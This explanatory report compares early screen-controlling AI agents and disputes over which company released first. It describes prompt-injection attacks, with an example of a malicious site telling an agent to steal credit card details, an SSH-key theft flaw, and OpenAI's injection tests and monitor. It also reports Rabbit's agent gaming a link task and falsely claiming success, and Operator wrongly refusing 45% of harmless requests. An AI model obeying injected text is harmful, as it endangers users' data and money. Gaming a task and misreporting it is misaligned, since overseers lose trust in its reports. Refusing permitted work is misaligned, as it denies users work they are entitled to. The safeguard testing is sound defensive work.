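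The claim to be first in the world is harder to defend, because researchers had built software that operated phones before October 2024. The ICLR 2024 slides from Tsinghua KEG (2024), the university laboratory that Zhipu grew out of, already include a "GUI Agents" example in which the user asks to change a phone's display to light mode. Zhipu can still argue that AutoGLM was the first to carry out such requests reliably on a real phone, but the team has not said how reliable an agent must be to qualify.

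## The view that start-ups and researchers were earlier than any of them

Several start-ups and research groups had screen-controlling agents before Anthropic's beta launch on 22 October 2024, and outsiders could use some of them. HyperWrite, which makes AI writing software, launched an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2023. That November, one of its developers published a free tool that operated a whole desktop from screenshots. Rabbit, a start-up that makes a pocket-sized AI device, opened a web agent to all its customers on 1 October 2024.

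Someone who thinks Anthropic or Zhipu was first can reply that most of the earlier systems were demonstrations or had waiting lists, that others were wrappers (software built around another company's general-purpose model), and that some did only a few things or did them badly. This is a good objection to the claim that Adept's ACT-1 or the original Rabbit r1 was first, but it doesn't rule out some of the other systems.

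### The demonstrations of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021, a developer showed an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web, clicked buttons and bought a pair of AirPods. In *The Self-Operating Computer Framework*, Bickett recalls it as the first computer-use agent he saw. In September 2022 he tried Natbot, a similar agent that its developer had written in a weekend and whose code was public. Natbot was more than a demonstration, because anyone who could run the code could use it, but Bickett doesn't say how well it worked.

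The start-up Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), dated 14 September, introduced a model the company had trained to use software. Through a Chrome extension, ACT-1 could observe a web page, click, type and scroll. In one video, a user types a sentence and ACT-1 does a job that might otherwise take ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Other videos show it working in a spreadsheet and looking up information online.

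According to Adept, ACT-1 chose its own actions, so it was not a scripted tool. But it worked from what Adept called a custom "rendering" of the page and chose among the buttons and fields available there. It therefore probably does not meet the strict definition of screen control.

Adept sped up its ACT-1 videos, called them a "capability preview" and offered the public no way to try the model. ACT-1 is good evidence that the idea is older than the five companies' launches, but it was not a release. If it counted as one, so would other unreleased work, such as the agents that OpenAI was reportedly building in February 2024. Amazon hired leaders and staff from Adept in July 2024, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Controls Computers*.

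### The browser agents of 2023

MultiOn, a start-up with two founders from Stanford, released a browser extension to a limited group in January 2023. That date comes from *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (Krishnan, 2024), which one of the start-up's investors published. People requested access through a form on MultiOn's Discord server. By November 2023, more than 30,000 people were waiting for the next launch.

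MultiOn co-founder Div Garg explained the software on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*. MultiOn condensed the page's structure into a short text description and could give each element an ID. GPT-4 chose the next action, and MultiOn checked the command for safety before carrying it out in the browser. Garg talked about adding screenshots, but said the agent had not needed exact coordinates.

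The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had asked MultiOn to add a colleague to a project on GitHub. It found the right page and the colleague's username, then got stuck until Labenz clicked the name himself. When he asked for the web addresses of his three most-liked LinkedIn posts, it reached his feed but never gave him the addresses. Garg admitted that the agent might behave slightly differently each time if it ran the same task ten times.

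This was a trial with outside users, much like the one Google ran for Project Mariner almost two years later. If invited tests count as releases for Google, they have to count for MultiOn too. MultiOn was earlier than all five companies, but only if such tests count.

HyperWrite also started with a restricted test, which its chief executive, Matt Shumer, said would be open only to selected users at first. He showed VentureBeat over Zoom how the agent could go to the Domino's website and begin ordering a pizza, but the demonstration stopped before payment.

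The public launch followed on 3 August 2023, according to *Personal Assistant by HyperWrite* (2023), a page on Product Hunt, where companies announce new products. That was more than fourteen months before Anthropic's beta. The agent was part of a Chrome extension, and HyperWrite tells users to submit a request and let the agent do the work. Bickett, who helped build the agent, believes it was the first web-browsing agent on the market.

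HyperWrite's agent seriously weakens the claim that Zhipu was the first company in the world to release such an agent to ordinary users. Zhipu's plug-in also ran in Chrome, and it offered only selected functions. The best reply is that HyperWrite's agent didn't look at the screen. According to Bickett, the language models behind such agents could process only a page's HTML code. But AutoGLM's browser agent may have relied on page code too, so the same objection could apply to Zhipu.

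There is also little independent evidence of how well HyperWrite's agent worked. VentureBeat saw one closed demonstration, and the Product Hunt page has five reviews.

### The dispute over the Rabbit r1

Rabbit began shipping the r1, a $200 device smaller than a smartphone, in spring 2024. The company said a "large action model" (LAM) would learn how people used apps and then operate the apps for them. At launch it worked with only four services, according to Fortune (2024): Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Engadget's *Teach mode, Rabbit's tool for automating R1 tasks, is now available* lists the LAM among the features that were missing at launch or did not work as promised.

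In May 2024, three software developers examined the servers that operated these services. Android Authority's *The Rabbit R1 might be (somehow) sketchier than first thought* (2024) reported one developer's claim that Rabbit was not using AI to work out how to operate the apps, and that its software followed a "hardcoded list of locations" to click. If the claim was right, the r1 was closer to robotic process automation than to Claude, because a programmer had chosen the clicks in advance.

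Rabbit replied in *on Playwright*, confirming that the r1 used Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, and saying that most companies offering such services used it or something similar. Rabbit also said that the LAM ran on separate servers and sent commands to the containers where the apps ran, so anyone looking inside them would find very little. That could explain why the developers found no AI model.

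But Rabbit didn't explain how the LAM chose each click. It described a trade-off between neural systems, which are flexible but slow and unstable, and symbolic systems, which are rigid but stable and efficient. It added that most consumer apps are structured enough for a state machine, a program that moves between fixed stages, to help operate most of their functions. This reads more like a defence of scripts than a denial that Rabbit used them.

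Rabbit later conceded in *LAM playground* that it had built the first version for a specific set of services, and that technical limitations had made it hard to add more. The developers' claim about the list of locations remains unproven, but even on Rabbit's account, the original r1 could operate only services that the company had prepared. That is too narrow to count as a general screen-controlling agent. People don't seem to have used it much either. Rabbit reported a little over 40,000 requests from "tens of thousands" of customers, which is about two each at most.

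Rabbit's next system, LAM playground, has a much better claim. Rabbit's *Teach mode is here* (2024) dates its launch for all r1 users to 1 October 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2024) repeats the date. Rabbit adapted the system from WebVoyager, a research agent published with the benchmark of the same name. Rabbit explains that the software gives the model a screenshot and the page's source code, then performs the model's actions through Playwright. It would attempt a task on any website.

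The reviewer in Android Authority's *I tried Rabbit's LAM Playground, and I'm still disappointed* found the agent frustrating. It searched for an iPhone case but could not solve Amazon's CAPTCHA. When asked for a blue case for another phone, it spent about 20 minutes switching between the same five colours, none of them blue. When asked to get from Wikipedia's page on Android to the one on the Samsung Galaxy Note 7 by following links, it typed the name of the second page into the search box and reported that it had won.

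These are poor results, but the agent was clearly making its own decisions, since nobody at Rabbit would have scripted it to cheat. Claude failed most of its OSWorld tasks too, so it would be unfair to count Claude but exclude LAM playground for being unreliable. Anyone with an r1 could use LAM playground without an invitation or programming, 24 days before Zhipu launched its plug-in. The r1 cost $200, but OpenAI later charged that much every month for access to Operator.

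Rabbit's "teach mode", in which the user demonstrates a task for the agent to repeat, is a separate feature. Twenty testers tried it from September 2024, but it did not open to all r1 users until 21 November.

### Free tools that operated a desktop

Bickett wanted an agent that could see the screen, so in October 2023 he tried LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that accepts images, but he could not get it to work reliably. On 6 November, OpenAI gave developers access to a version of GPT-4 with vision. Bickett connected it to his program and asked it to write a poem in a new note. The model gave a mouse position, clicked on the note and typed a poem.

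He published the program later that month as the Self-Operating Computer Framework, and it soon became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program used the same loop as the later agents, with four possible actions: click, type, press a key or finish. To help the model aim, Bickett laid a grid over each screenshot. The model estimated the target's position as percentages of the screen's width and height, and the program converted them to pixels.

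This was very close to what Anthropic released almost eleven months later. It worked from screenshots, was not confined to a browser and was open to any developer. It required some technical skill, but so did Anthropic's beta. The main differences are that Bickett had not trained the model and gives no success rates.

In January 2024, Open Interpreter's *The New Computer Update* added an "OS mode" to another free program. The model could name text or describe an icon, and a separate tool would find it on the screen and click it. Open Interpreter calls the mode "highly experimental" and has the model take shortcuts where it can, such as opening applications through the Mac's search bar. Only this mode controls the screen. By default, the program writes and runs Python code, as Willison reports in *open-interpreter* after asking it for the largest files on his desktop.

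Microsoft researchers followed in February with *UFO* (2024), an agent for Windows that also used GPT-4's vision. It read the screen together with information from Windows about each application's buttons and menus. The researchers tested it on nine popular applications. In their main example, it gathered material from a Word document, a photo and a slide presentation, then wrote and sent an email. They published the code and described UFO as the first agent made specifically for Windows, which is a narrower claim than being the first desktop agent. Agent S, a research system from October 2024, also used general-purpose models.

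### Trained models and wrappers

Anthropic and OpenAI trained models to operate screens. A wrapper instead gives an existing model screenshots and turns its answers into clicks, without changing the model. MultiOn, Self-Operating Computer and UFO were all wrappers around GPT-4.

An experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent shows how much this difference could matter. In *AppAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 45 tasks in nine Android apps, including Gmail and Google Maps, with a limit of ten steps per task. When GPT-4 had to supply the coordinates of each tap, it completed one task (2.2%). The researchers then used Android's description of the screen to number each button, so that GPT-4 could write "tap(5)" instead. It then completed 48.9% of the tasks.

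The Tencent researchers also let the agent explore each app beforehand and write notes on what the buttons did, which raised the success rate to 73.3%. Notes the agent made while watching a person use the app raised it to 84.4%, and instructions written by people raised it to 95.6%. A good wrapper could make up for much of what the model lacked, at least on short tasks. But the numbered buttons depended on Android's description of the screen. Self-Operating Computer had no such description, so it probably missed its targets often. The Tencent test is only indirect evidence of this, because it was run on phones and did not use Bickett's grid.

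*Mobile-Agent* (2024), released in January, used separate visual tools instead of Android's description of the screen to find text and icons in the screenshot. Both phone agents came out many months before AutoGLM. The phone maker Honor showed its own assistant on 23 October 2024, a day too late to affect Anthropic's claim but two days before AutoGLM. This would weaken Zhipu's claim to the first phone agent only if Honor's customers could use the assistant straight away, because a demonstration alone, like ACT-1, is not a release.

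Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI published CogAgent in December 2023. It was a model in its own right, which anyone could download, so the objection to wrappers does not apply to it. Many vision models of the time shrank images to 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs small text and icons. CogAgent added a second image-processing component that accepted 1120 by 1120 pixels. The researchers trained it on 400,000 screenshots of web pages, with 140 million questions and answers linking parts of the image to the page's code. They also had people annotate more than 2,000 screenshots from phones and computers with possible tasks and how to do them.

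CogAgent used only screenshots, but on two standard tests, one for websites and one for Android, it beat language models that were given the page's code. These tests are easier than operating a live computer because the model only has to predict the next action from the task, the current screen and the previous actions. On a live website, a wrong click can take the agent to an unexpected page, and it then has to recover.

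| System | Open to outsiders without an invitation | Worked from the image alone | Model trained for screen control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-1 | No | No | Yes |
| MultiOn | No | No | No |
| HyperWrite's agent | From August 2023 | No | Unclear |
| Self-Operating Computer | From November 2023 | Yes | No |
| CogAgent | From December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| AppAgent | From December 2023 | No | No |
| Open Interpreter's OS mode | From January 2024 | Not always | No |
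| UFO | From February 2024 | No | No |
| Original Rabbit r1 | From spring 2024 | Disputed | Disputed |
| LAM playground | From October 2024 | No | Probably not |

Excluding a product because it runs on another company's model is hard to justify, since someone ordering a pizza through HyperWrite had no reason to care who trained the model. HyperWrite and LAM playground therefore both count as earlier consumer releases if the definition allows agents to read page code. Self-Operating Computer counts as an earlier developer release even under the strict definition. None of the three contradicts Anthropic's claim, which was about a frontier model whose maker offered computer use as a feature.

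CogAgent comes closer to contradicting Anthropic's claim, because the people who trained the model also released it. Anthropic can answer that an 18-billion-parameter research model was not at the frontier and that predicting the next click differs from completing a task. But anyone who counts ByteDance's UI-TARS as a release because people could download it should count CogAgent too. Counting CogAgent would help Zhipu's case more than the start-ups', since Zhipu's researchers helped build it ten months before Anthropic's beta.

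## The view that Google and OpenAI were level but released later by choice

On this view, OpenAI and Google were about as far along as Anthropic in October 2024 but chose to release later, mainly because they worried about safety. A company may not let other people use its agent until long after the agent first works. OpenAI was building software to control people's devices by February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's beta, and Google already had a browser agent in development when the beta opened.

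Google and OpenAI had certainly started work on their agents before Anthropic's launch. But there is little evidence that either had an agent as good as Claude then, and press reports from the time suggest both agents were unfinished.

### OpenAI's work before the launch

On 7 February 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was developing an agent that would take over a customer's device. The customer might ask it to copy data from a document into a spreadsheet, or to fill in expense reports and enter them in accounting software, and the agent would click, move the cursor and type as a person would. The software would also book flights, plan trips and gather public data about companies, according to Gomes and Sriram in *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks*, a Reuters summary of the report.

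The Information's source for this was one unnamed person, who was describing work in progress. The report is good evidence that OpenAI had the idea early, but it is not evidence of how well the software worked.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024) reported on 13 November, three weeks after Anthropic's launch, that OpenAI's leaders had told staff that day they would release an agent codenamed Operator in January, as a research preview and through the company's API. OpenAI had several agent projects under way, and the one nearest completion was a general-purpose tool for the web browser.

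If OpenAI's most advanced agent was still only near completion in mid-November, OpenAI had probably not finished it by 22 October, which weakens the claim that it was level with Anthropic. OpenAI may still have had a prototype as capable as Claude, which was itself unfinished and failed most of its tests. But the scores OpenAI published for Operator's model date from January, so they don't show how capable any prototype was in October.

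OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, keeping to the date staff had heard in November. Developers did not get access until March.

### The model behind Operator

Operator ran on the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), a model OpenAI based on GPT-4o. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI used supervised learning to teach the model to read a screen and click accurately, then reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events. Some of the training data came from people who demonstrated tasks on a computer. OpenAI must have done most of this work in 2024, but it has not said when the model first worked well.

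CUA worked from the pixels on the screen and used a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it meets the strict definition of screen control. OpenAI published these scores at launch:

| Benchmark | CUA | Previous best using the screen, mouse and keyboard | Previous best by a web-only agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | Not applicable | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
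| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | Not given |

The 22.0% on OSWorld is Claude's 50-step score, and CUA also did better with more steps.

On the two web benchmarks, CUA did only about as well as the best agents that others had built specifically for browsing. Matching them with a model that could also operate a desktop was new.

OpenAI also gave CUA some everyday requests in Operator, ten times each, to illustrate its strengths and weaknesses.

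| Request | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Create a shopping list of seven products in the to-do app Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular American songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target and check whether the drink is gluten-free | 9 |
| Find a concert hall in London for a given date and price, with exact hours and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
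| Find the same concert hall without the finishing time or the hint | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle by price, size and energy efficiency | 3 |

Ten attempts are too few to give precise success rates, but the two concert hall results suggest that a user could considerably improve Operator's chances by explaining how to use the website. This makes Operator a less convincing substitute for a person, who would normally find the filters without help.

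CUA was especially bad at copying long strings of random-looking characters. In one safety test, it had to find the genome of an Ebola virus in a public database and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never reported the letters correctly. When it needed a password-like key or a Bitcoin address, it usually made mistakes because it read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

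OpenAI released less than it had built by giving Operator's users only a browser, as the argument from caution would predict. But CUA failed more than 60% of the OSWorld tasks, and OpenAI described it as not yet highly reliable on operating systems. OpenAI may have restricted Operator as much because CUA performed poorly as because it feared what a capable agent might do.

### The safeguards that OpenAI added

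OpenAI's safeguards are relevant to the timing of its launch because it had to build and test them first. They covered harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attempts to trick it through websites.

OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, and the other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

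The main remedy was to have Operator ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or placing an order. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

Some tasks required more from the user:

- **Takeover:** When the user took over to log in or pay, Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what they entered, according to OpenAI.
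- **Watch mode:** On email and other sensitive sites, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusals:** Operator was supposed to decline bank transfers and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. In a test with artificial examples, it refused 94% of such tasks.

The caution led Operator to refuse more harmless requests. It wrongly refused 45% of those in a standard set of tests for ChatGPT, while GPT-4o refused 10%.

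OpenAI tested the model against prompt injection using 31 situations that had fooled earlier versions. Without any protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions to ignore such attacks lowered the figure to 47%, and the final model's training and instructions lowered it to 23%. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining cases and considered only one truly concerning.

A second model monitored the screen and paused Operator if it detected a suspected attack. In a test with 77 attacks, this monitor missed one, which failed against Operator anyway. It also raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Willison links to a false alarm shared by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The user had asked for a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request", and the monitor flagged the caption as a possible attack.

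These figures come from OpenAI's own tests using attacks that it or its hired testers had already found. They show that the company did substantial work on the problem before January, but they don't measure how well Operator would cope with new attacks.

### Whether fear of prompt injection delayed Operator

In early January 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had not yet released its agent because of prompt injection. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* is the fullest public retelling. In one example, a user sends the agent to buy something online, and it ends up on a malicious site containing instructions to forget the purchase, log in to the user's email and steal their credit card details. An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent is riskier than a chatbot because it encounters more hostile text as it browses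 and can do more harm once an attacker has misled it.

Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but released its agent anyway, advising developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), updated on 7 January, reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba publicly criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have met "tons of hate" for doing the same. Landymore and The Decoder both took the account of the delay from The Information, so they are not independent sources for it.

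Anthropic's launch did carry a security risk. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a post about the launch by the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish. On the first day, Ladish's colleagues found a vulnerability that could let an attacker steal a user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers.

But Anthropic had released Claude with some safeguards. A user called Nearcyan, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, eventually got Claude to order him lunch, but found that Anthropic had trained it to resist logging in to accounts and buying things. His agents had worked better with the previous version of Claude, which was more willing to make purchases. Training Claude to resist these actions would limit some of the damage from a prompt injection, but would not prevent the theft of an SSH key.

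It is also unclear what OpenAI delayed. Bloomberg reported the plan for a January launch almost two months before The Information explained the delay. OpenAI met that date, so concern about prompt injection didn't push the launch beyond January. The concern could have affected the schedule earlier, but none of these reports mentions an earlier target date that OpenAI missed.

The explanation suits OpenAI, which would prefer customers to think it had been careful rather than slow, and Zaremba had an interest in criticising a competitor. His remark is also about how the public would have reacted, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's agent could do in October.

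OpenAI also cannot have been waiting for a solution to prompt injection, because it did not have one in January. The system card calls resistance to these attacks "still an open research problem". On launch day, Willison expected people to find new attacks that worked, and recommended starting a fresh session for every task so that Operator would not still be logged in to anything from an earlier task.

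The problem has outlasted Operator. In December 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported OpenAI's view that these attacks might never be fully solved. In August 2026, instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages still succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average in the company's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If OpenAI had insisted on a full solution, it would not have released an agent at all.

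It is plausible that OpenAI waited only until it had reduced the danger enough to release the agent to paying customers. The fall from 62% to 23%, together with the monitor, was a large improvement. But the safeguards were part of the product, and OpenAI was still building them. If it needed until January to make Operator safe enough, Operator was not ready in October, even if it could already click and type as well as Claude.

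The companies also started with different users: subscribers for OpenAI and developers for Anthropic. When OpenAI offered its own model to developers in March, it too supplied a ready-made container and recommended isolated environments, though some of its staff had found that advice inadequate. OpenAI went further than Anthropic by admitting only selected developers and keeping Operator's checks for suspicious instructions.

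Caution can also be a reason to release early. Anthropic said it preferred to find the problems while its models were weak. Mowshowitz found it "weird" that Anthropic had gone first but thought its reasoning sound. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) also noted that week that Anthropic, despite its reputation as the more safety-conscious company, had overtaken OpenAI, perhaps because both had come to think that early use makes AI safer. OpenAI defended Operator's limited release as a way to learn from real use, and it could have given the same reason for a small trial in October.

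### How OpenAI widened access

On 11 March 2025, 140 days after Anthropic's beta, OpenAI released a preview of CUA to selected developers in its top three account tiers (OpenAI, *New tools for building agents*, 2025). It charged $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Developers could now use the model outside a browser, but OpenAI warned that it was more likely to make mistakes there and recommended human supervision.

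One early customer, Luminai, automated the processing of applications for a large community service organisation. OpenAI says this took days, after conventional robotic process automation had struggled for months. OpenAI was selling the model and chose this story, so it is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that outsiders had begun using the model for the repetitive office work The Information had described a year earlier.

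On 23 May, OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, its newer reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). In tests of agent tasks, the new version refused 13% of harmless requests, down from 30%. Its susceptibility to prompt injection fell only slightly, from 23% to 20%. The version for developers remained based on GPT-4o.

OpenAI then merged Operator with deep research, its tool for writing long reports from web sources. It released the combined product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). The agent had its own virtual computer and could use a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line or direct connections to services, so screen control was now one of several methods. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month, and Plus and Team subscribers got 40, but the agent was not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.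 Operator's separate website was to close a few weeks later.

OpenAI said the new agent was riskier overall than Operator because it had more tools and more users, but released it with extra safeguards. So by July, OpenAI was willing to accept more risk in return for wider use.

Demand was lower than OpenAI had hoped. The Information reported that about four million people, or 11% of paying subscribers, used ChatGPT agent each week around its launch. Weekly users fell below one million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, partly because people did not know what to use it for.

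### Google's Jarvis and Mariner

On 26 October 2024, four days after Anthropic's launch, The Information revealed that Google was developing an agent called Project Jarvis. It would take over a person's web browser to do research, buy a product or book a flight. Three people with direct knowledge of the project described it as similar to what Anthropic had just announced. Google could not have created it in four days, so the project must have begun before Anthropic's launch.

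Two of the sources said Google planned to preview Jarvis as early as December, alongside its next main Gemini model, which would help power it. This suggests that Google was waiting for the new model, which is a simpler explanation for the timing than caution.

On 6 November, an early version of Jarvis appeared on the Chrome Web Store. Engadget's *Google accidentally leaked a preview of its Jarvis AI* says that a reporter tried the extension, but it lacked the permissions it needed to do anything. Google removed the page that afternoon. The leak shows that Google had an extension by early November, but it was not a release, because nobody outside the company could use the extension. For the same reason, the leak is not evidence of how well the agent worked.

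Google introduced the agent as Project Mariner on 11 December, along with Gemini 2.0. (Google's New Zealand site gives the date as 12 December, probably because of the time difference.) Trusted testers could install it in Chrome, and it asked them before making a purchase. In the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described Google's approach to agents as "exploratory and gradual". They said Google was training Mariner to put the user's instructions ahead of any it found in emails, documents or websites.

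This supports the idea that Google was being careful. But the company also admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, which is reason enough not to release a product to the public. The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry lists it as "not deployed" and records no published safety evaluation, so there is less evidence of safety work for Mariner than for Operator.

Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, working as a single agent. The AI Agent Index lists 90.5% without describing the set-up, so the two figures may come from different configurations. Either score is good, but WebVoyager is an easy benchmark. Google's announcement gave no OSWorld score for Mariner, so it doesn't show whether Mariner could have operated a whole desktop as Claude did.

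Ordinary customers in the United States could pay to use Mariner from 20 May 2025. *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) announced a subscription at $249.99 a month, with half off the first three months for new customers. Subscribers could run up to ten tasks at once.

By this stage Mariner no longer had to take over the user's own browser. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explains that the agent worked on virtual machines while the user watched, ready to pause it or take control. Users could also teach it a task by recording their screen and talking through the steps. Google still called it an early research prototype and warned that its safety features might fail.

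Paying customers therefore got Mariner four months after Operator, and at a higher price. If Google had been ready in October 2024, it would have waited seven months to sell its agent, the last four while OpenAI was already selling one. Caution may explain that delay, but the slowness and errors that Google acknowledged explain it at least as well.

### Google's computer-use models for developers

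Google first offered developers a screen-controlling model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, on 7 October 2025, 50 weeks after Anthropic. In one of Google DeepMind's demonstrations, the model looks through pet owners' sign-up details, adds any pet living in California to a spa's customer database and books a follow-up appointment. Google shows the recording at three times normal speed.

The model scored just over 70% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with a delay of about 225 seconds. Google says the model led the alternatives on that benchmark, on WebVoyager and on AndroidWorld, which tests phone control. Some of the results came from Google and others from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. A separate safety service checked every action the model proposed, and developers could require the model to ask before taking risky ones.

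Before this release, some Google teams were already using the model to test software, and versions of it powered Mariner and parts of Google Search. This is the clearest evidence that Google kept a working agent from outside developers for a while, as this view claims. But it concerns 2025 and does not show that Google had anything comparable in October 2024.

The same announcement contains the strongest evidence that Google was not level. Google had tuned the model mainly for web browsers and said it was "not yet optimized" for controlling desktop operating systems, whereas Claude had been able to control them from the start. Nothing in Google's releases suggests that it could match Claude on a desktop at the time of Anthropic's launch, though it may have chosen to concentrate on browsers.

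| Stage | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First press report | 7 February 2024 | 26 October 2024 |
| Announcement | 23 January 2025 | 11 December 2024 |
| First access for paying subscribers | 23 January 2025, at $200 a month | 20 May 2025, at $249.99 a month |
| First access for developers | 11 March 2025, selected customers | 7 October 2025, public preview |
| End of the original product | Merged into ChatGPT agent from 17 July 2025 | Closed on 4 May 2026 |

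Google later moved screen control into its main models. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, announced it as a built-in tool on 24 June 2026. Developers could now build agents for browsers, phones and desktops, and the model scored 78.4% on OSWorld, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Whatever its reason for leaving out desktops in 2025, Google had added them within nine months. In July, Google reported in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that the next version scored 83.0%.

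Mariner had closed by then. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Google moved staff off the project in March and was transferring most of its features to the Gemini API and a newer product, Gemini Agent. The article suggests that Mariner closed because processing so many screenshots was slow and expensive, and because users had turned to agents that could edit files and write code. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) gives the closing date as 4 May. Android Authority dates Mariner's introduction to Google's I/O conference in May 2025, when subscribers got access, but Google had announced it five months earlier.

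### Whether an unreleased agent can count

Even if OpenAI had an agent as good as Claude in October 2024, the two companies would not necessarily have been level, because Anthropic also had its agent before launch, when six companies were trying it. Comparing the companies by ability would require knowing when each first had an agent that met an agreed standard, and none of them has published that date.

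Outside use is easier to establish. Security testers hired by OpenAI used Operator before January, but the system card does not give their start date. Google's trusted testers were starting to use Mariner on 11 December. Neither fact shows that outsiders had a working agent from either company by 22 October.

The scores from December and January also don't show whether Google and OpenAI were level with Anthropic in October. Google had seven weeks after Anthropic's launch to improve its agent, and OpenAI had thirteen. A company that spent those weeks training its model could have published the same results as one that had finished in October and waited.

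## The view that ByteDance's open UI-TARS had caught up within three months

On 21 January 2025, 91 days after Anthropic's beta and two days before Operator, ByteDance published UI-TARS, a screen-controlling model that anyone could download. Its largest version beat both OSWorld scores that Anthropic had published for Claude. On this view, Anthropic's head start over ByteDance lasted less than three months.

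UI-TARS had a convincing lead over Claude at 15 steps, but its lead at 50 steps was small enough to be due to chance. An ordinary person would also have found UI-TARS much harder to use than Operator.

### When people could download it

ByteDance's research site dates the paper by Qin and colleagues to 21 January. ByteDance created the code repository on 19 January, though it may have been private at first. It was public by 05:26 UTC on 21 January, when an outside catalogue recorded it with six stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks.

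The model files appeared at about the same time. ByteDance uploaded *UI-TARS-7B-DPO*, a mid-sized version, on about 21 January, according to its file list. The download page for the largest version, *UI-TARS-72B-DPO*, was public by 22 January. Both dates are before OpenAI released Operator on 23 January.

### What a user needed to run it

The three sizes had about 2 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. ByteDance released all three under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including in commercial products.

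In its instructions, ByteDance assigns one graphics processor to the 7B model, which takes up about 16.6 GB, and four to the 72B model, which would take up about 144 GB at two bytes per parameter. Few people had that much hardware at home, but they could rent a server. ByteDance offered a compressed version but warned that its performance "cannot be guaranteed" and advised people to use the full version.

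A separate application connected the model to a Windows or Mac computer. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS Desktop*, a Mac user installed the application, gave it permission to record the screen and control the computer, and entered the address of a running copy of the model. The user could then type requests in ordinary language. ByteDance's two demonstrations showed the model checking the weather in San Francisco and posting "hello world" on Twitter. ByteDance advertised "fully local processing", but this was true only for people who ran the model on their own hardware, because anyone using a rented server had to send screenshots to it.

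It is less clear when the application first worked properly. Ecosyste.ms' *UI-TARS-desktop* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, dates the application's repository to 19 January. But the release notes in the entry show that version 0.0.1 fixed scrolling and dragging, and version 0.0.2 fixed a stop command that did not take effect immediately. The claim that ByteDance had caught up by 21 January therefore depends more on the model than on the application.

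### How one model got from screenshots to actions

UI-TARS does the planning and the grounding in a single model. Qin and colleagues built it by further training Qwen2-VL, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts text and images, on about 50 billion tokens. Aguvis-72B, another research model based on Qwen2-VL, scored 10.3% on OSWorld, less than half of UI-TARS's score, so ByteDance's own training made a large difference.

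On each turn, the model receives the user's request, all its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five latest screenshots. It writes a new thought and then an action. The limit on screenshots keeps the input to a manageable length, but it also means that to use a price from a page shown ten steps earlier, the model must have written the price down.

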